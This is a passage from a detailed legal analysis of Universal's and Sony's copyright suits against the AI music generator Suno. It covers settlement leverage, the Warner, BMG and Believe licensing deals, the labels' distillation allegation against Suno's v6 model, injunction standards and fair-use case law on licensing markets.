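Suno raised more than $400 million in June 2026 at a valuation of $5.4 billion, according to Music Business Worldwide. The labels had asked to add the 61,026 recordings a few weeks earlier, so the investors had either heavily discounted the $9 billion maximum or agreed to their terms before the labels made that request. Two million subscribers at Suno's list prices of $8 to $24 a month would bring in $192 million to $576 million a year. Suno could pay for a settlement at the *Bartz* rate with less than half of what it raised in June. An award at the *Tenenbaum* rate would equal a quarter of Suno's valuation, and the company might well be unable to pay it.

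This range makes the case hard to settle, because the two sides could agree about fair use and still be hundreds of millions of dollars apart. If both gave the labels a 40% chance of winning the second suit, the claims would be worth about $72 million at the *Bartz* rate and about $542 million at the Tenenbaum rate.

The labels also want an injunction, a court order to stop infringing. This would once have threatened Suno's survival. The threat is smaller now that Suno has v6, which it describes as licensed, unless the labels can show that v6 also relies on infringing material. Suno still lacks permission to use the two largest catalogues.

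Universal and Sony risk losing licensing income as well as this lawsuit. If the court ruled that training is fair use, every AI developer in the United States would conclude that it can train on records without paying, at least if it gets the copies lawfully. Licences would still be worth something because they can cover artists' voices and names, remixes of particular recordings, and use in countries where the law is stricter, as Suno found in Munich. But their price would surely fall, for renewals as well as new deals. Settling before summary judgment would protect the labels from that risk.

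The labels also have leverage through their contracts with streaming services. Boles reports that Suno accuses them of using their catalogues to extract anti-AI promises from platforms, and cites Universal's removal of its music from TikTok in 2024. If the services refused to pay for AI songs, Suno's paid plans would appeal much less to people who hope to earn money from their tracks. Apple says it does not currently exclude AI music from its royalty pool.

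Suno wants to use these contracts against the labels, arguing that guaranteed minimum payments and clauses that keep AI songs out of royalty pools would protect the labels from dilution. It has asked Apple for a witness to testify about Apple's licensing talks with Universal and Sony. Apple has already answered six subpoenas and is resisting this request. A magistrate judge in California was due to hear its objection on 1 December. If Apple has to testify, the contracts may weaken the labels' evidence of market harm, even though they strengthen the labels' commercial position.

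The labels have the better facts, since they have matched the recordings and Suno admits the downloading, but Suno is better placed to wait. Neither advantage is likely to force a deal before the fair-use motions.

### Where the talks have stuck

The record companies have wanted a deal since at least June 2025, when Bloomberg Law's *Record Labels in Talks to Settle Fights With AI Firms Udio, Suno* (2025) reported that all three majors were seeking licence fees and a small stake in Suno and Udio. Warner settled with Suno that November, but Universal and Sony did not. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno's licensing talks with major labels in limbo with 'no path forward'* relays an April 2026 *Financial Times* report that their talks with Suno had stalled. Someone involved in the talks said there was "no path forward with the current proposal".

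Accounts differ about the reason. The *Financial Times* said the labels rejected Suno's way of distributing AI music. AI Law Wiki's *UMG Sony Suno Settlement Impasse April 2026* (2026), a weaker source, cites disagreements over fees and equity. Both explanations may be right, but distribution is probably the harder problem, judging by what happened at Udio.

Universal settled with Udio in October 2025, and Warner followed in November. Music Business Worldwide's *On… Suno, Songkick, and a Reddit Revolt* reports that Udio stopped letting users download their songs and gave paying subscribers 48 hours to save existing ones. Universal's Michael Nash said the aim was to avoid "direct cannibalization" of its artists' releases. Songs that stay on Udio can't compete with those releases for plays on Spotify. Warner let Suno keep downloads, with monthly limits.

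Suno would find Universal's terms very hard to accept, because Suno charges users for the right to use songs commercially, and that right is worth little if they can't take the songs off the platform. Universal would weaken its arrangement with Udio by giving Suno more freedom. Money can't easily resolve this, since the two sides disagree about what the product should be.

Universal and Sony are also bargaining without knowing what Warner got. They asked for the settlement terms in discovery, and Magistrate Judge Levenson refused, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno fights to keep Warner Music settlement terms away from UMG*. The labels objected in April, arguing that he had treated the agreement as little more than a settlement of old claims. If Warner licensed its catalogue for a good price, the deal would give them a benchmark for their own talks and evidence that a market for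 training licences exists.

### Musicians who want a share

Settling has a cost for the labels too. The American Federation of Musicians, which represents tens of thousands of instrumental musicians, has sued Warner and Universal in New York over their deals with the two AI companies. The union's *Complaint and Jury Trial Demand* relies on a "new use" clause in its labour agreement with the labels. If a label uses recordings for a purpose the agreement doesn't cover, the clause requires it to identify them to the union and pay the musicians who played on them roughly what they would have earned had they made the recordings for that purpose.

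The union says that training an AI model is such a use, and that the labels have neither paid the musicians nor identified the recordings. It believes the settlements included money for past infringement as well as future income, but it makes these claims "on information and belief", so it has evidently not seen the settlements. *AFM Union Battles UMG and Warner Over AI Licensing Payouts* (Houghton, 2026) described the dispute as ongoing in September.

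Sony has settled with neither AI company and is not a defendant. Universal now has to allow for a similar claim on anything it gets from Suno, and the complaint mentions a possible future deal between Universal and Suno. The case is also awkward for Universal in Boston, where it presents its lawsuit as a defence of working musicians.

### How much leverage came from the leak

The labels had nearly all of their bargaining power before the leak. They were asking for fees and equity a year earlier, and by July 2026 they could already cite the Anthropic settlement, Suno's admission about YouTube, and the matched recordings. The talks had stalled by then, and there is no public sign that the leak restarted them.

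The leak gave the labels some help with proving wilfulness and a few new questions to ask in discovery. It also encouraged at least one other rights holder to sue, and Chen reported that Suno was still gaining new opponents in November. That doesn't necessarily help Universal and Sony, because with more claimants, a settlement with any two of them resolves less of Suno's legal exposure, and Suno has to hold back more money for the rest. Suno's last reported valuation dates from the month before the story came out, so it can't show whether the leak worried investors.

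## What Suno's move to licensed music changes

Suno signed its first licence with a major record company on 25 November 2025, almost eight months before 404 Media reported the leak, so the leak did not cause Suno's move to licensing. The hacker stole the code that month, but the major labels had been discussing licences with Suno since at least June. BMG signed four weeks after the story came out, and Believe signed eight weeks after. The publicity may have sped up those deals, but nothing in the reporting suggests it did, and Suno had already promised to launch licensed models in 2026.

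### The Warner, BMG and Believe deals

Warner gave Suno music for training new models and dropped its lawsuit over the old ones. In TheWrap's *Warner Music Group Settles $500 Million Suno Lawsuit, Sets AI Partnership*, Warner's chief executive, Robert Kyncl, says that its artists and songwriters can choose whether new AI songs may use their names, likenesses, voices and compositions. A singer can therefore stop Suno's users from making songs in her voice, but it is much less clear that she can keep her recordings out of the training data. Suno's chief product officer, Jack Brody, says in Music Business Worldwide's *Suno launches v6 AI music models in partnership with WMG, BMG, and Believe* (2026) that Warner "basically figured out which music to hand over", which suggests that the company, rather than its artists, chose the music.

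According to Rolling Stone India, neither side disclosed the financial terms. Suno bought Warner's concert-listings service, Songkick, as part of the deal, so even the total price would not show how much Suno paid for training rights. MusicRadar's *Artists and songwriters will have full control* reports that Warner did not say which artists had opted in.

BMG, which belongs to the German media group Bertelsmann, announced its deal with Suno on 12 August 2026. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno inks global licensing deal with BMG* reports that the deal covers both recordings and compositions and settles Suno's earlier use of them. The outlet's *5 things to know about Suno's BMG licensing deal* notes that BMG had never sued Suno.

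It is unclear what artists opt in to under the BMG deal. Bertelsmann's *BMG and Suno Forge AI Music Alliance* (2026) says only that the agreement protects and pays artists and songwriters "who choose to participate". Schmahl, writing for the music-technology site Gearnews, takes this to mean that Suno gets no music from artists who stay out, even for training. But Shulman (2026), in *Announcing a Landmark Global Partnership with BMG*, invites artists to opt in to "new economic opportunities", which could refer to later products instead. Shulman is Suno's chief executive, so his wording is a reason to be cautious about Schmahl's reading. The companies have not published the price or said whether artists who stay out will share in the money for past use.

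Believe, a French company that distributes music for independent artists and labels, announced its deal on 8 September, the day before Suno launched v6. The deal covers participating artists and labels at Believe and its subsidiary TuneCore. Believe had blocked the distribution of songs made with Suno as recently as April, according to Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG*. It is unclear from the reports whether Believe gave up any claims over past use. Brody told Axios that Suno's agreements include revenue sharing but declined to give financial terms.

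### What went into v6

Suno released three models on 9 September: v6, a less predictable version called v6-wild, and the free v6-mini. Brody said that Suno was retiring its older models the same day. *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Suno had agreed to do this in the Warner settlement.

Brody says that Suno trained v6 "entirely from scratch" on different data from earlier versions. Training from scratch normally means starting with random parameters rather than adjusting those of an existing model. He describes the data as a mix of licensed music and user data, and credits much of v6's improvement to what Suno's team had learned.

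The licensed part was probably mostly Warner's at launch. Axios reports that Suno trained v6 on Warner's music and was only then adding music from BMG and Believe, and Music Business Worldwide reports that BMG's music "has begun being added", although Constantin's headline names BMG as well.

Brody also says that the data "doesn't include data from Universal or Sony". That may be true of recordings, but a Warner record can contain a composition that belongs to Universal's or Sony's publishing arm. Published accounts don't cover how Suno obtained permission for the compositions on Warner's records. This would make little difference to the labels' suits, which are only about recordings, but it may matter to publishers.

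Suno has described the user data in more than one way. It told Music Business Worldwide that Brody meant preference data, not audio uploaded by users. Suno generates two versions of each song a user requests and records signals about which one the user preferred. This explanation does not clearly rule out training on songs that Suno's older models generated. Suno's terms of service let it use both uploads and generated songs to improve its models, so its users had given it permission to train on either.

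After the labels sued again in September, Suno said it had trained v6 on partners' licensed content, its team's accumulated learning, and users' interactions. In Schwarzkopp's German version of the statement, those interactions include users' contributions and preference signals. Begeek's French report, *Suno pensait avoir blindé son IA musicale, Sony et UMG ripostent* (2026), refers to the community's creations and preferences. "Contributions" or "creations" could well mean generated songs.

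Schwarzkopp also reports that Shulman told a *Billboard* podcast that v6 builds on the outputs, experience and user data of earlier versions. If that paraphrase is accurate, it is closer to the labels' account than to what Suno told Music Business Worldwide. Schwarzkopp goes too far in writing that Suno's later statement confirmed it had trained v6 on older models' outputs. The statement is consistent with that claim but doesn't plainly confirm it.

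Axios calls what Suno learned from its earlier models "technical and preference learnings", and Brody cites research on how Suno designs its models and tunes them to users' tastes. After several generations of models, Suno's engineers presumably knew a good deal about which methods worked. They could apply that knowledge to v6 without copying another Universal or Sony recording.

### The allegation against v6

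The labels' allegation about v6 is part of the second suit. Schwarzkopp quotes it from the complaint the labels filed in Massachusetts on 18 September, and Begeek connects it with the same 60,202 recordings. None of the claims PayAuthors lists from that complaint is specific to v6, so the allegation presumably supports the copying claims.

If Judge Saylor pauses the second suit, the dispute over v6 will probably stop too. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *UMG Recordings v. Suno* reports that the two sides had jointly proposed a schedule that allowed for discovery in that suit. Under a pause, the labels might have to wait until after the fair-use ruling to examine v6's training data.

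The labels say that Suno copied their recordings to build its old models, then trained v6 on songs those models generated. They call this *knowledge distillation*, which means training a new model to reproduce the behaviour of an older one. For example, an engineer could have an old model generate a million jazz songs and train a new model on them. The new model might then produce convincing jazz even though it was never trained on a real jazz recording.

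Distillation works well for many kinds of AI model, so the labels' account is technically plausible. But they have to show that the new model, v6, takes something they own. In their complaint, they argue that the value of their recordings passed into the old models, then into those models' songs, and finally into v6. Copyright protects a recording's actual sounds, not its value as such, and section 114(b) lets anyone imitate those sounds in a new recording.

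If one of Suno's old songs contains a piece of a label's recording, copying the song copies that piece again. But if every sound in the song is new, it is hard to see what v6 could have taken from the label. The labels would then have to persuade the court that sounds generated by an unlawfully trained model are not independent of the recordings it was trained on, which no US court appears to have held.

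Their "poisoned tree" phrase adapts a rule from criminal procedure, under which courts exclude evidence police found through an illegal search. Copyright law has no general rule that everything a company builds using an infringing copy also infringes. The closest equivalent is probably the copyright owner's right to profits "attributable to the infringement", which might cover some of Suno's income from v6. To claim those profits, the labels would have to give up statutory damages.

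How much v6 could carry over depends on what Suno used.

| Material | What could carry over from the labels' recordings | What the labels would need to show |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters of an older model | Anything that model had memorised | That Suno did not really train v6 from scratch |
| Songs generated by older models | Pieces of the original audio, if any survived in the songs | Matches between those songs and their recordings |
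| Users' choices between two versions | No recorded sound | That the law reaches indirect benefits |
| Engineers' knowledge | No recorded sound | That the law reaches indirect benefits |

A user's choice between two songs shows only which one they liked better. Millions of these choices could steer v6 towards the kind of sound that older models got from hit records, but they contain no audio. The labels' case against v6 is therefore much stronger if Suno trained it on generated songs than if it used only preferences. The leaked code is too old to show which it did. The labels' experts could fingerprint v6's training files as they did the older models' files, but fingerprints identify copied audio and are unlikely to flag a song that is merely in the same style.

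Owners of compositions would have an easier time. A generated song that repeats a protected melody can infringe the composition even if every sound in it is new. If Suno trained v6 on generated songs like those GEMA produced in its tests, it would have copied those compositions again. But GEMA used the original lyrics in its prompts, and users may rarely have generated songs so close to the originals.

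Proving the allegation wouldn't increase the maximum damages in the second suit, because the court makes only one award per recording. The labels could still use v6 to argue that Suno kept infringing after they sued, which bears on wilfulness. They could also use it to ask for an order against the product Suno now sells.

Defending v6 could also weaken Suno's fair use defense. Brody says that much of what makes the new models better is "not the data it is trained on", and Suno calls v6 its best model yet. The labels can therefore ask why Suno needed their recordings in 2023. Suno could answer that it had no comparable user feedback then, and that years of feedback on the older models made v6 possible. But that answer would support the labels' claim that v6 depends on those models.

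On market harm, v6 may help Suno argue that most of the competing songs would have appeared without the unlicensed copying. To make that argument, Suno would have to show that v6 is independent of the older models.

### Why licences do not erase past copying

A company infringes copyright when it unlawfully copies a recording, and licensing other recordings later does not change that. Retiring the old models ended their use but did not undo the copying done to train them. A copyright owner can give up its old claims, as Warner did and as BMG did for Suno's past use, but neither could give up claims that belonged to Universal or Sony.

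Suno still faces claims from many other music owners. ChatGPT Is Eating the World counts nine US music cases against Suno in three federal districts. According to Music Business Worldwide, the Danish rights society Koda sued in Copenhagen in November 2025, and its Canadian counterpart SOCAN brought a claim a week before Suno launched v6. Round Hill Music, a publisher, sued Suno and Bright Data on 17 August, about a month after the leak revealed that Suno had used Bright Data's proxies. Round Hill says its damages could approach or exceed $1 billion and that it does not intend to settle.

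The case law is against the labels if they argue that Suno admitted it needed permission when it started paying for music. In *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose*, a rap group had asked the song's publisher for permission and been refused. The Supreme Court said the request might just have been an attempt to avoid a lawsuit, and did not count it against the group's fair-use defence. In *Bill Graham Archives v. Dorling Kindersley*, a 2006 case about concert posters in a book on the Grateful Dead, the book's publisher had paid other owners for images. The Second Circuit held that the publisher could still claim fair use for the posters it hadn't paid for.

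Suno also had good reasons to sign even if it believed its training was lawful. The Warner deal ended part of an expensive lawsuit. It also gave Suno access to artists' voices and names, which a fair-use ruling on training would not have provided.

### What an injunction could still do

The record companies sought an injunction when they first sued, according to SiliconANGLE's *Warner Music inks Suno deal amid cooling tensions over AI-generated music* (2025). In the second suit, Universal and Sony want Suno to stop using their recordings immediately. Proving infringement would not be enough to get such an order. Under *eBay v. MercExchange*, a 2006 Supreme Court patent case, a plaintiff seeking a permanent injunction must also show that it has suffered irreparable harm and that money is not an adequate remedy. The judge then weighs the hardship to each side and the public interest. Courts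 commonly apply the same test to copyright.

Suno's move to licensed music weakens the labels' case on several of these points. Suno has retired the models the labels originally sued over, and it says the new ones contain none of their data. A judge has less reason to forbid something a company has already stopped doing. But a defendant can't defeat an injunction just by stopping, since it could start again once the case is over. Suno still maintains that it was entitled to train on the labels' recordings, so the labels can argue that only a court order will keep it from doing so again. Suno can answer that it agreed with Warner to retire the old models, although Universal and Sony may have no right to enforce that agreement.

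A court order against new copying would have little effect on Suno if its account of v6 is accurate. The labels could also ask the court to order the old training files and models destroyed, which the copyright statute permits for infringing copies and for articles used to reproduce them. The reports say that Suno retired its old models but don't say that it deleted them, and Suno must keep relevant evidence while the lawsuits continue. If the labels did ask for destruction, it would matter in the Boston case whether a model counts as a copy of the songs it was trained on, much as it did in the Munich case.

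Only an order against v6 would seriously threaten Suno's business, and to get one, the labels would have to prove the link they allege. Even then, a judge might find a complete ban disproportionate if Suno could remove the disputed material and retrain the model.

The labels also have to make two arguments that are in tension. On fair use, they say there is a market for training licences, which implies that they would accept money for this kind of copying. To get an injunction, they have to say that money can't repair the harm. Universal can reconcile the two by arguing that it will license its music only on terms that protect its other sales, as in its agreement with Udio, whose users can't take AI songs off the platform. *eBay* helps the labels because the Supreme Court refused to treat an owner's willingness to license as an automatic bar to an injunction.

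### Whether the deals prove a market for training licences

In the second suit, the labels cite Suno's agreements with Warner, BMG and Believe as evidence that a licensing market exists, according to Schwarzkopp. The labels argue that if AI companies buy the right to train on music, a company that trains without paying deprives the owners of a fee. This kind of harm doesn't depend on market dilution, since a label would lose the fee even if nobody listened to an AI song.

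Suno can reply that the argument is circular, because the owner was entitled to a fee only if the use was unfair, which is what the court is trying to decide. Every defendant in a fair-use case used something without paying, so if lost fees always counted, the fourth factor would favour the owner in every case.

Courts have usually dealt with this by limiting which fees count. In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), an oil company's researchers had photocopied articles from scientific journals. The Second Circuit counted the lost licence fees because publishers already had a workable system for selling permission to photocopy. It considered only markets that were "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed". The same court limited that approach in *Bill Graham*, holding that a copyright owner can't take control of transformative uses simply by offering licences for them.

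Both California judges refused to count lost training fees as market harm. In *Bartz*, Judge Alsup accepted that a market for licensing books to AI developers might develop, but said it was "not one the Copyright Act entitles Authors to exploit". In *Kadrey*, Judge Chhabria relied on the circularity argument. He held that lost fees for a transformative use don't count, whether or not such a market existed. His ruling on this is especially useful to Suno because he was otherwise very sympathetic to claims of market harm.

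By contrast, Judge Bibas found in *Ross* that harm to a potential market for AI training data was enough for the fourth factor to weigh against fair use, even though Thomson Reuters had not shown that it sold such data. He also found that Ross's use was not transformative. The US Copyright Office took a middle position in its 2025 report, concluding that unlicensed training should count against developers under the fourth factor where licences are available to meet their needs.

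These rulings can be reconciled, because Chhabria excluded licence fees when he thought Meta's use was transformative, and Bibas counted them in a case where the use was not. Under the same approach, Suno's deals would strengthen the labels' case if Judge Saylor thinks Suno copied songs to make a substitute for them, but would do little for it if he thinks the training was transformative. The deals seem unlikely to decide fair use on their own.

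The labels can also point to deals that don't involve Suno. CMS's *AI developers pivot to licensing* (2025) cites a report that Universal, Sony and Warner had all licensed their catalogues for training to the start-up Klay Vision. These licences are probably better evidence than Warner's deal with Suno, because they include Universal and Sony and CMS does not describe them as settling a lawsuit. Universal and Warner have also granted Udio licences, but only as part of settling their claims against it.

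Suno can reply that these deals came after it had collected much of its data in 2023 and 2024, when a start-up might have had great difficulty licensing enough music to train a song generator. The labels can answer that the fourth fair-use factor includes potential markets and that Suno never asked for licenses. Even so, a few deals in late 2025 don't prove that Suno could have licensed what it needed two years earlier at a price it could afford.

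Suno may also deny that its own deals are training licences. Brody told Music Business Worldwide and Axios that it is wrong to think of the partnerships as deals about data, because their main purpose is to build new products with artists. That description is reasonable, since the agreements also cover voices, names and revenue sharing. But Suno trained v6 on the music it received, so the deals included training rights.

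### Using settlements as evidence

Rule 408 of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars a party from using a settlement to prove or disprove the validity or amount of a disputed claim. The labels therefore can't present the Warner settlement as proof that Suno infringed. Without the rule, defendants would be reluctant to settle with one plaintiff for fear of helping the next.

A court may admit a settlement for a purpose other than proving whether a disputed claim is valid, and the labels would say they want only to prove that a licensing market exists. Suno could answer that this still uses the settlement to prove the claim is valid, because the existence of a market bears on fair use, which decides the claim's validity. Both arguments are reasonable, and Judge Saylor could also treat the licence for future training separately from the release of past claims.

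The BMG deal raises a similar problem even though BMG never sued, because Rule 408 can apply to a disputed claim that nobody has taken to court. The Believe deal may be easier to use as evidence, since nothing published about it mentions past claims. Licences that Universal and Sony sold to developers they had no dispute with would avoid the problem.

Even an admissible settlement may be a poor guide to price. A developer might pay extra to end a lawsuit, or an owner might accept less because it fears losing. The price of the Warner deal also reflects Songkick and any uses of their voices that artists agree to allow Suno. Axios reports that Suno had more than $300 million in annual recurring revenue as of February 2026. At that rate, 10% of its revenue would be more than $30 million a year, but nobody outside the deals knows what share Suno pays or how its partners divide it. Magistrate Judge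 Levenson has refused to let the labels see Warner's terms. Unless Judge Saylor overrules him or Suno discloses the terms voluntarily, the labels can cite the fact that the Warner deal exists but can't use its price to calculate what they lost.
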